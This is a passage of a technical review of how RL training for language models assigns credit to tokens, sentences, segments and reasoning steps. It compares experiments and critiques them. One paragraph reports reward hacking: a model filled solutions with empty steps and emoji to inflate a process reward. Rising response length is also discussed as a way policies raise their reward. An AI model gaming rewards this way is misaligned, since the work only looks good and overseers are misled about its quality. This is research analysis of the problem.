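Wang and colleagues found that, among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy, where the model was most uncertain, were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Just over half of all tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain ones forking tokens, because the reasoning can branch there.

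They then varied the randomness of the two groups separately. Raising a language model's temperature spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens, so the model picks unlikely ones more often. Lowering the temperature only at uncertain positions, those above 0.672 nats, reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it only at the other positions. Raising it at the uncertain positions worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense. These results suggest that the two kinds of token have different functions, and that the model benefits from variety at uncertain positions but needs precision at the rest. They don't show that only the uncertain tokens affect the result, since extra randomness at near-certain positions did the most damage.

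For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips problems whose responses are all right or all wrong and lets token probabilities rise further in a single update. One version updated the policy on every token, and the other on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Both calculated rewards and advantages in the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, and average response length in tokens.

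| Model | Tokens in the update | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Six benchmarks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

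Ignoring four-fifths of the tokens did not harm the smallest model and helped the two larger ones. The gains were largest on AIME. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 11-point gain on AIME 2025 is about three more problems solved. On MATH500 and Minerva, two of the easier or broader benchmarks, the 32B model gained about half a point or less. Responses also became 24% to 61% longer, and some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. But length can't explain all of it, because the 8B model's responses became 37% longer and its scores hardly improved.

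For the 8B model, it made little difference whether the update used the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 14B and 32B models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Wang and colleagues also trained the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and its accuracy fell substantially even though this run used four times as many tokens as the top-20% run. This is better evidence for the view than the top-20% result alone, which would also be possible if almost any fifth of the tokens were enough.

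Wang and colleagues attribute their results to exploration. Average entropy over all tokens stayed highest when they trained on the top 20% of tokens by entropy. It was lower with the top 10%, 50% or 100%, and much lower with the bottom 80%. A policy whose outputs stay varied finds more kinds of solutions to learn from. If this explanation is right, training on uncertain tokens may help by keeping the policy's entropy from falling too early, whether or not those tokens decided the outcome.

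Although the 32B model was trained only on mathematics, the versions that used the top 10% or 20% of tokens also did better than the all-token version on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Evidence from outside the Qwen family is weaker. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions from a Qwen model. Training on the top 20% of tokens then worked better than training on all of them, but they consider this result less convincing because both versions scored low on AIME.

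Training also barely changes which positions are uncertain. When Wang and colleagues compared the 14B model before and after training, the most uncertain 20% of positions overlapped by 86.7%. An entropy rule could therefore keep selecting much the same positions throughout training, whether or not they still affect the reward. *ARCA* describes a more serious version of this problem for LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original model and training small additional matrices. These matrices change the model's probabilities only slightly, so weights based on entropy or surprisal mostly reflect the original model's uncertainty.

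### Uncertain tokens in right and wrong responses

The top-20% rule selects uncertain tokens whether or not the response was correct. He and colleagues ran what they call a four-quadrant experiment, sorting tokens by whether the response was correct and whether the entropy was above or below the average for the group of responses. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of the four sets separately, with two 120-step runs per set. They tested every version on AIME 2024 with 32 attempts per problem and recorded average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once.

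Training on the low-entropy tokens from correct responses took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on the high-entropy ones. The share of problems solved at least once was also 12% lower. The policy became more accurate on its usual solutions but lost variety. As the number of attempts per problem rose to 256, it ended up solving fewer AIME problems than the untrained model.

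In wrong responses, too, the high-entropy tokens were more useful. Discouraging them improved the policy about 1.5 times as fast as discouraging the low-entropy tokens, and led to higher accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that most low-entropy tokens in a failed solution are sound, such as the notation for a fraction, so penalising them adds noise. The high-entropy tokens produced the larger gains even though they made up only about a quarter of all tokens.

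The experiment doesn't fully separate credit from update size, because uncertain tokens also tend to produce larger updates. He and colleagues show that the change to a chosen token's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so the policy would learn slowly from near-certain tokens even if they deserved as much credit. They also found more very uncertain tokens in wrong responses than in right ones. Uncertain choices may cause failures, or a model may become uncertain after it has already gone wrong.

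Their training method, Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO), keeps every token but adjusts the advantage according to entropy:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{new}}_{t} = \hat{A} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\hat{A}) \, C_t, \qquad C_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{H_t - \mu_H}{\sigma_H},\; -\frac{|\hat{A}|}{\varphi},\; \frac{|\hat{A}|}{\varphi}\right)$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in the group of responses, and the clip function keeps $C_t$ within the two limits. The adjustment reinforces tokens at uncertain positions more strongly in correct responses and penalizes them more strongly in wrong ones. He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\varphi$ to 2, so the adjustment never exceeds 10% of the original advantage. An advantage of 1 can rise to 1.1 at an uncertain position or fall to 0.9 at a near-certain one.

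They compared HAPO with other methods, including the top-20% rule, on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-8k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.8 | 53.9 |
| DAPO | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 47.9 | 53.7 |
| HAPO | 48.6 | 57.0 |

HAPO beat DAPO by 1.4 points on the larger model and 1.9 on the smaller one. The top-20% rule beat DAPO by 0.7 points on the larger model but lost to it by 1.4 on the smaller one, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more. Some of these differences are hardly larger than the effect of a small change in settings. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.3 reduced the 7B average from 48.6 to 47.3, and raising it to 0.4 gave 47.8.

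He and colleagues also switched off the adjustment for one set of tokens at a time. The 7B model's average fell to 47.4 when they switched it off for uncertain tokens in correct responses, and to 47.2 for uncertain tokens in wrong ones. Switching it off for near-certain tokens gave averages of 48.1 and 47.7, respectively. The order matches the four-quadrant experiment, but the gaps are again about as large as the fluctuations between values of $\alpha$.

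### The warning about low-probability tokens

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) recommended almost the opposite in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They looked at the probability of the token the policy chose, rather than the entropy of its position, and concluded that unlikely tokens already have too much influence on training.

Their reasoning starts with the way a language model produces probabilities. It gives each of the $N$ tokens in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the advantage is positive, the gradient raises the score of the chosen token in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's own probability. The size of the gradient $g$ with respect to the scores therefore lies between two limits:

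$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N-1}}\;|\hat{A}|\,(1-\pi) \;\le\; \lVert g \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\;|\hat{A}|\,(1-\pi)$$

This leaves out a small correction for how far the policy has moved since it generated the response. Yang and colleagues prove similar limits for every layer of the network. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but a token of probability 0.1 produces a gradient roughly 90 times as large as a token of probability 0.99.

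Updates to different tokens also interfere with one another because the tokens share the same parameters. Yang and colleagues examined this with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Updating a 7B model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating it on those likely tokens directly. In ordinary training, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens with a positive advantage became more probable, although the update was supposed to raise the probability of all of them.

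Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each advantage by $\alpha\pi + (1 - \alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, a token of probability 0.1 keeps 73% of its advantage and a token of probability 0.99 keeps almost all of it. Lopti updates the policy first on tokens with a probability of at most 0.5, then separately on the more likely ones. The second update can correct harm from the first. Reversing the order made the results worse than ordinary GRPO, and training eventually collapsed.

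On the puzzles, reweighting improved a 3B model's performance by 35.9% over GRPO, Lopti improved it by 38.5%, and both together improved it by 46.2%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. With one set of training problems, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.0% to 40.0% with reweighting and 39.6% with Lopti. With another set, it rose from 39.8% to 41.1% with reweighting and 40.7% with Lopti. Reweighting also needs tuning for each task, since the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.2 to 0.3 for the puzzles but 0.1 for mathematics.

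When Yang and colleagues ignored the high-probability tokens altogether, performance on the puzzles fell far below that of ordinary GRPO. This is the clearest conflict with Wang and colleagues, who ignored 80% of tokens without harm. The experiments used different models and tasks, but they also removed different tokens. Suppose a policy chooses one method with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The entropy is 0.673 nats, just above the threshold for the top fifth of tokens in Qwen3-8B's responses, so an entropy rule with that threshold would keep whichever method the policy chose. A rule that ignores tokens with a probability above 0.5 would discard the preferred method and learn only from the less likely one. Both results can therefore be correct, because near-certain positions may contribute little while the likely choices at uncertain positions are important.

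### The Relative Surprisal Index

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, try to reconcile the two recommendations by dividing the surprisal of the chosen token by the entropy of its position. Their Relative Surprisal Index is

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{H_t} = 1 - \frac{h(y_t)}{H_t}$$

The index averages 0 over the tokens the policy could choose at a position, and it can't exceed 1. It is positive when the chosen token was less surprising than average for its position and negative when it was more surprising. Lv and colleagues update the policy only on tokens whose index lies within an interval, such as −6 to 0.9. The upper limit is meant to exclude predictable tokens, and the lower limit extremely unlikely ones.

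The index measures a token's surprisal relative to the entropy at its position. If a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the unlikely one has an index of −6.1, which is just outside the interval. If one token has probability 0.5 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, each of the others is far more surprising, but the entropy is also much higher, so its index is only −0.83, which is inside the interval.

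Lv and colleagues also connect the index to the gradient. If the score of the chosen token changes slightly, the relative change in the size of the gradient, divided by the relative change in entropy, equals 1/RSI. This gives the index a mathematical meaning, but the derivation doesn't involve the reward. The index describes how a token's gradient responds to a change in the policy and doesn't measure whether the token helped produce the right answer.

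They tested the index on Qwen2.5 models with recent problems from AIME and the AMC, an easier competition. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | GRPO | Top 20% by entropy | Method of Yang and colleagues | RSI interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | 11.83 | 14.25 |
| 3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 18.32 | 21.83 |
| 7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 28.87 | 31.24 |

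The index gave the best result at every size and also shortened the responses. Most of the gain came from AMC problems, where accuracy rose by about 4 to 6 points, compared with less than 1 point on AIME. Both limits seemed useful. For the 3B model, accuracy was 19.14% without the upper limit and 18.45% without the lower one. Fixed limits on probability, such as 0.1 to 0.9, did worse than GRPO, so adjusting for entropy made a difference in these experiments.

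However, the gain depended heavily on the upper limit. Lv and colleagues used 0.95 for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 7B model. With a limit of 0.9 for all three, the gains over GRPO would have been 0.54, 3.30 and 0.08 points. They also used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between otherwise identical runs.

The index also differs from the entropy rule more than its purpose suggests. If a token has a probability of 0.999 and only one alternative, its index is 0.87. The intervals for the 1.5B and 3B models keep this token, even though the entropy of its position is just 0.011 bits and the top-20% rule would discard it. The index selects tokens by how unusual they were for their position, even where the policy was almost certain, so the improvement on those two models doesn't show that training should concentrate on uncertain positions.

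## The view that rewards should attach to complete phrases or sentences

Training on uncertain tokens changes which parts of a response learn from the reward, but the reward still covers the whole response. Other researchers would instead reward each phrase or sentence. They argue that a single token is too small to judge and that one score per response gives too little feedback. A phrase or sentence would be long enough to mean something and short enough to provide several scores per response.

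Yin and colleagues object to token rewards because a typical reward model processes text from left to right, so it scores the fragment "redd" before processing the rest of the word. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, add that even people find it hard to label individual tokens, though they readily mark an essay piece by piece.

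Token credit also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose the name "bristlecone" raises a policy's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. If the name is one token, that token has an advantage of 0.4. If it is split into three tokens and the chance rises to 0.85, then 0.88, then 0.9, their advantages are 0.35, 0.03 and 0.02. The total is 0.4 either way. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) uses this invariance to argue for larger units, but accepts that the credit of a single token is well defined. A fragment can raise or lower the expected reward before the word is complete. Credit for smaller units is harder to estimate in practice because their effects are smaller and an algorithm must estimate more of them from the same number of responses.

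Critics of a single reward argue that it becomes harder to learn from as responses get longer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that training with one final reward grew less stable on longer responses, while training with each of several denser rewards remained stable.

### Rewarding segments

Yin and colleagues cut responses into segments using an entropy threshold, set at 1.75 in their main experiments (about 2.5 bits if the unit is nats). They measure entropy with a model trained only to imitate example responses. They reason that a phrase is fairly predictable once it has begun, but the start of the next phrase is not. The cuts therefore fall at the kind of position that the top-20% rule selects for training, but in this method the predictable tokens after each cut also share in the reward.

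The reward model learns from the average of a response's $K$ segment scores:

$$e(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Suppose the four segments of the response about old trees score −0.5 for the remark about consensus, 2.0 for "bristlecone pines", 0.1 for the location and 0.8 for the age. The average is 0.6. If the rejected response averages −0.2, the Bradley-Terry model gives the preferred one a 69% chance of winning. The human label constrains only the two averages, and many other segment scores would fit this pair equally well. The model can learn to favour the species name only by comparing many pairs in which specific answers beat vague ones.

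Before training the policy, Yin and colleagues put the scores on a common scale. Standard RLHF subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated from a large sample of responses. That doesn't work well for segments because their typical score depends on where they occur. Responses often open with a greeting or a similar phrase, which tends to score low. Compared with the average segment, every greeting would look like a mistake, and the policy would learn to be impolite. The method therefore estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each relative position $p$, which runs from near 0 at the start of the response to 1 at the end:

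$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

The four coefficients come from a regression on 60,000 examples. After this adjustment, a greeting counts against the policy only if it is worse than most openings.

PPO then trains the policy to maximise the sum of the adjusted scores, with each segment's score split evenly among its tokens. Reward-model training used the average of the segment scores, so the two stages treat length differently. Ten segments that score 0.2 each have the same average as twenty such segments, but only half the sum.

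### Results for segments

Yin and colleagues compared four units of reward on Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model judges the responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Its raw win rate is the percentage of comparisons won, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses. Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison on 500 difficult requests, but the results here are not corrected for length. MT-Bench scores each of 80 conversations out of 10.

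| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length in characters | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |

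Segment rewards scored highest on every benchmark. Sentence rewards beat response rewards on AlpacaEval's raw win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and lost only on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, by 1.5 points. That loss is weak evidence against sentence rewards, because with 805 prompts the standard error of a raw win rate near 30% is about 1.6 points. The table therefore only partly supports Yin and colleagues' conclusion that sentence and token rewards generally failed to improve on a single reward, especially on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

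The case against token rewards is even weaker for the other two models, on which Yin and colleagues didn't test sentence-level rewards. Both models had been trained on example responses but not yet on preferences.

| Model | Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length in characters | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini | response | 19.39 | 14.78 | 1,542 | 19.5 | 7.26 |
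| Phi3.1-mini | segment | 26.19 | 23.85 | 1,795 | 28.5 | 7.49 |
| Phi3.1-mini | token | 22.48 | 19.25 | 1,687 | 23.2 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | response | 21.20 | 20.99 | 2,218 | 18.7 | 7.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | segment | 25.11 | 28.57 | 2,264 | 30.4 | 7.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | token | 23.84 | 20.87 | 1,744 | 26.0 | 7.13 |

Although a token may be an awkward unit to judge, token rewards beat response rewards on all four measures for Phi3.1-mini and on three of four for Llama. The exception was Llama's raw win rate, which was 0.12 points lower with token rewards. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi3-mini scored 81.6% before training. Its score fell to 77.8% after training with response rewards, but rose to 84.1% with sentence rewards, 86.7% with segment rewards and 87.3% with token rewards.

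The comparison between tokens, segments and responses is also cleaner than most because the same procedure produces all three, using different cutoffs. A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment, and a cutoff of 1,000 leaves the response whole. Yin and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 1.5, 1.75, 2 and 2.25 on Phi3-mini. The cutoff of 1.5 produced shorter segments and a weaker policy, while the other three worked well.

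### The effect of normalization and splitting

The choice of unit mattered less than how the method adjusted the scores. In a test on Phi3-mini, Yin and colleagues kept the segments but replaced the adjustment for position with simpler adjustments.

| Adjustment of segment scores | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length in characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.64 | 24.10 | 2,446 | 29.9 |
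| one mean for all segments | 17.34 | 22.11 | 2,420 | 31.3 |
| mean of final segments | 20.30 | 24.72 | 2,551 | 29.2 |
| mean for each position | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |

The simpler adjustments reduced the length-controlled win rate by 11 to 14 points, whereas the best and worst units in the main comparison were only 5.5 points apart. Segments would therefore have come last if Yin and colleagues had chosen any of the simpler adjustments. With a single mean for all segments, the trained policy had a lower length-controlled win rate than the model before training. Yin and colleagues say they tuned the other units to make the comparison fair, but they don't say which adjustment the sentence version used.

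They also tried two alternatives to dividing a segment's score equally. One gave every token the segment's full score, so a ten-token segment with a score of −2 contributed −20. Responses shrank to 1,795 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 26.34. The other put the whole score on one token and gave the rest 0. This lowered the length-controlled win rate to 25.98 and lengthened responses to 2,666 characters. However, it matched the equal split on the raw win rate and beat it on Arena-Hard, 39.1 to 34.0.

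Yin and colleagues attribute both results to the very low scores of some segments in long responses. Repeating such a score penalizes length too much, and surrounding it with zeros weakens the penalty. The explanation about zeros is incomplete, because a segment's total reward is the same whether one token receives it or all its tokens share it. Only the timing within the segment differs, which affects how PPO estimates advantages.

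### Rewarding sentences by the change they make

Qiu and colleagues score sentences differently. A reward model that reads from left to right has seen the whole response so far when it reaches the end of a sentence, so its output there is a judgement on everything up to that point. To isolate sentence $c_i$, they subtract the score at the end of the previous sentence:

$$\hat{r}(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

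Rewarding each sentence by the change in score resembles using an advantage, which is also a change in expected reward. Suppose a response has three sentences, and its score starts at 0 and moves to 0.2, 1.4 and 1.1. The sentences receive rewards of 0.2, 1.2 and −0.3. The third reward is negative because that sentence lowered the score, even though the score is still high.

To learn from preferences between whole responses, the model has to combine these differences. Simply adding them would achieve nothing, because the intermediate scores cancel and leave 1.1 − 0. The score of the prompt is the same for both responses in a pair, so the training loss would depend only on the score of each complete response, as in an ordinary reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by giving each sentence a weight that the model learns:

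$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\,\hat{r}(c_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

The vector $q$ represents the whole response and $k_i$ represents the text up to the end of sentence $i$. The weights add up to 1, and a sentence gets more weight when its $k_i$ is more similar to $q$. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the three sentences contribute 0.04, 0.60 and −0.09. The intermediate scores no longer cancel, so the preferences also train the model to score unfinished responses.

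In policy training, each token receives the weighted rewards of its own sentence and all later ones, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The tokens of the first sentence receive 0.55, those of the second 0.51 and those of the third −0.09. A single reward for the whole response would have encouraged the third sentence along with the others. The training algorithm, Reinforce++, limits updates in the same way as PPO but has no critic.

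Qiu and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 judge the results. The win rates compare each Llama model with its own version before reinforcement learning, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | response | 55.97 | 71.55 | 467 | 74.9 |
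| 3B | sentence | 60.32 | 78.39 | 558 | 76.0 |
| 3B | token | 55.06 | 70.06 | 2,190 | 74.7 |
| 8B | response | 59.73 | 69.25 | 1,587 | 58.7 |
| 8B | sentence | 71.52 | 75.65 | 1,447 | 63.0 |
| 8B | token | 60.88 | 73.60 | 2,105 | 63.8 |

Sentence rewards scored highest in every comparison except Arena-Hard with the 8B model, where token rewards scored 0.8 points higher. On AlpacaEval, the lead is large for the 8B model. The size of the lead for the 3B model is less certain, because a second table in the paper lists a length-controlled win rate of 58.77 instead of 60.32 for what appears to be the same model. All the training runs used a single random seed.

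The sentence-level reward model also chose between two responses more accurately on RewardBench, scoring 2.7 points higher than the response-level model on average and 7.1 points higher on reasoning. Such gains don't guarantee a better policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, observe that progress on tests of reward models has not carried over to their effectiveness in later use.

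### Why the rankings of sentences differ

Yin and colleagues found that rewarding sentences gave the lowest length-controlled win rate of four units, while Qiu and colleagues found that it gave the highest of three. The two groups define a sentence differently. Yin and colleagues cut at every comma, colon, semicolon, full stop and line break, so they would divide "They are old, tall and slow to grow: most live for centuries" into three sentences. Qiu and colleagues use a neural network to find sentence boundaries, and cut at commas only when a sentence exceeds a maximum length.

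The "sentences" in the first study may therefore be little longer than its segments. Yin and colleagues report that segments averaged 10 to 22 tokens at the cutoffs that worked well, but also that they averaged about 3 to 7 words. These figures are hard to reconcile, since common English words rarely need three tokens each. If the token count is correct, many of the comma-separated "sentences" would be shorter than a segment, and their poor result would be weak evidence about the effect of unit size.

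The studies also combine scores differently, and one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments helps test whether this explains the conflict. They replaced the weighted differences with a plain average of the scores at sentence ends, which is close to Yin and colleagues' method. The 3B model's raw win rate was then 70.75, slightly below the 71.55 it reached with response rewards, but its length-controlled win rate was still well above that of response rewards, at 59.53 against 55.97. Yin and colleagues found the reverse, with sentence rewards ahead on the raw win rate and behind on the length-controlled one. The method of combining scores clearly matters, but it can't explain the disagreement by itself.

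The two studies also differ in other ways, so the conflict cannot be attributed to any one cause. Yin and colleagues trained their reward model on a mixture of about 700,000 preferences, used PPO with an adjustment for position, and compared their policies with a fixed reference model. Qiu and colleagues trained theirs on 64,000 pairs, used Reinforce++, and compared each policy with its own starting point.

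But response length may help explain the results. In both studies, the reward unit that led to the longest responses did poorly once the benchmark corrected for length. In the first, the sentence-trained policy wrote the longest responses and came last. In the second, token-trained policies wrote the longest responses, almost four times as long as those from sentence rewards on the 3B model, and came last or second to last.

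### Why dense rewards can change length

When a response receives many rewards, a policy can raise its total by writing more units instead of better ones. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded a small model for each step of a mathematical solution as well as for the correct answer. The model learned to write empty steps such as "Understand pattern", which the reward model scored at up to 0.98, and then filled the page with single words and emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146, although a correct answer earned only 1.

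One of their remedies was to reward the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. If ten filler steps each score 0.9, the scores add up to 9, but the differences between them are all 0. Qiu and colleagues' sentence rewards are also differences, and the weights on them add up to 1 however many sentences there are. Both features limit what a policy can gain by adding filler. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues say their token-level baseline adds up the scores of every token, which may explain why its responses are very long.

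Yin and colleagues' method has no such limit, but its adjustment for position serves a similar purpose. It sets the average reward of a segment to about 0, so an ordinary extra segment has little effect on the total reward. This protection may weaken during training because the regression uses responses collected beforehand. As the policy improves, its segments should score above the old average, so each extra segment tends to add reward. This could account for some of the growth in length, though Yin and colleagues didn't test it.

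Small units don't always make responses longer. In their study, token rewards produced the shortest responses of any unit on Phi3-mini and Llama-3-8B. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes how adding up step rewards encouraged extra thinking steps, while an unsuitable baseline penalised responses with more steps until the model wrote everything as one enormous step. Whether training encourages more or fewer units depends on whether an additional unit has a positive or negative reward on average.

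The problem also occurs without dense rewards. Singhal, Xu and Goyal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that longer responses accounted for much of the increase in reward. Training with length as the only reward reproduced most of the improvement over the original models. They traced the problem mainly to reward models that had learned a bias towards length from the preference data. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports the same tendency in RLHF and RLVR. Its method, which rescales rewards according to response length relative to the group, cut token use on reasoning tasks by over 40% without losing accuracy.

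A unit can therefore get a higher raw win rate just by making responses longer. The length-controlled win rate is the better guide here, although it relies on a statistical correction and doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding.

### Scoring one unit and rewarding another

Both studies tried using a reward model trained on one unit to reward another. Phrases and sentences may have two advantages, better scores and more frequent feedback, and these hybrids help separate them. The table shows AlpacaEval results. The smaller unit is the segment for Phi3-mini and the sentence for the Llama models.

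| Policy | Reward model scores | Policy receives rewards for | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | responses | responses | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 |
| Phi3-mini | responses | segments | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 |
| Phi3-mini | segments | responses | 27.15 | 28.20 | 2,079 |
| Phi3-mini | segments | segments | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 |
| Llama 3B | responses | responses | 55.97 | 71.55 | 467 |
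| Llama 3B | responses | sentences | 57.90 | 54.91 | 219 |
| Llama 3B | sentences | responses | 60.32 | 77.27 | 623 |
| Llama 3B | sentences | sentences | 60.32 | 78.39 | 558 |
| Llama 8B | responses | responses | 59.73 | 69.25 | 1,587 |
| Llama 8B | responses | sentences | 65.03 | 68.76 | 1,437 |
| Llama 8B | sentences | responses | 63.41 | 70.87 | 1,550 |
| Llama 8B | sentences | sentences | 71.52 | 75.65 | 1,447 |

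On Phi3-mini, the segment-level reward model gave no benefit when Yin and colleagues averaged its scores into a single reward. The whole improvement came from rewarding each segment separately. On the 3B Llama model, the sentence-level reward model produced almost the full gain even with one reward per response, so more frequent rewards added little beyond its better scores. On the 8B model, better scores raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points, and rewarding each sentence separately added another 8.1.

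When a response-level model was used to score smaller units, Phi3-mini ended up worse than before training and wrote very short responses. Such a model has learned to judge only complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones may be meaningless. The same approach sharply reduced the raw win rate of the 3B Llama model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that it also lags behind ordinary response rewards overall, but their 8B results contradict this, with gains of 5.3 points on the length-controlled win rate and 2.7 on Arena-Hard, and a loss of only 0.5 on the raw win rate. A response-level model can evidently provide some usable information about sentences, at least when its scores are used as differences.

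### Tests with more of the method held fixed

*S2T-RLHF* compares different units of credit with the same reward model, which scores only complete responses. It estimates each sentence's importance by replacing the sentence with alternatives and recording how the score changes, then divides the response's reward among the sentences accordingly. A small network can then divide each sentence's share among its tokens. The policy was Gemma-2-9B, trained with PPO on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

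| Division of the reward | Wins against response rewards | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| by sentence, equal within sentences | 48.5% | 39.1% |
| equal between sentences, by token within them | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| by sentence, then by token | 53.3% | 38.3% |

All three divisions beat a single reward, and the combination did best. Dividing by token did slightly better than dividing by sentence, which doesn't fit well with the claim that tokens are too small to judge. *S2T-RLHF* argues for sentences mainly on stability. In the first 1,000 steps, the training objective's average change between steps was 0.0013 with sentences, 0.0062 with tokens and 0.0113 with a single reward. However, the margins of error were between 0.022 and 0.034, larger than any of these averages. In other runs at higher learning rates, the token version drifted faster from the original model, which better supports the stability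 claim.

*AnchorCredit* (2026) found almost no difference between rewarding sentences and rewarding tokens on a narrower task. A model reasons about a product and then states several attributes, and a program checks each one separately. Sending the reward for an attribute to the relevant sentences instead of the relevant tokens reduced the error from 27.0% to 25.1% for weight and from 20.4% to 19.7% for dimensions. On a third attribute, rewarding tokens did better by 0.15 points.

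All these methods divide an existing judgement. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead collects labels for the phrases themselves. GPT-4o writes a critique of a response and then marks the phrases it praised or faulted. A reward model learns to do the same. Each token in a praised phrase receives +1, each token in a faulted phrase receives −1, and the rest receive 0. The paper tests this on summaries of Reddit posts using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase rewards scored 0.291, a single reward 0.262 and dense token labels 0.196, about the same as the model before reinforcement learning.

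This result favours phrases, but the token labels were also of poorer quality. They covered about 70% of the tokens, many of them function words, while the phrase labels covered about 30%. The phrase method also had access to GPT-4o's reasoning. In a programming experiment, models trained with phrase rewards based on that reasoning solved 66.1% of problems on average, compared with 62.5% for models trained with a single reward for the whole response. When GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first, the figure fell to 59.2%, which was worse than using a single reward.

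## The view that credit belongs to reasoning steps

Many researchers who work on mathematics favour the reasoning step as the unit of reward because a line of algebra either follows from the lines before it or doesn't, whereas people may disagree about whether a phrase makes an answer more helpful. A step is usually a line or paragraph of a solution, although some methods start a new one where the model's confidence drops. Process supervision gives feedback on every step, and a process reward model learns to score each one. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, and an outcome reward model learns to score the whole solution.

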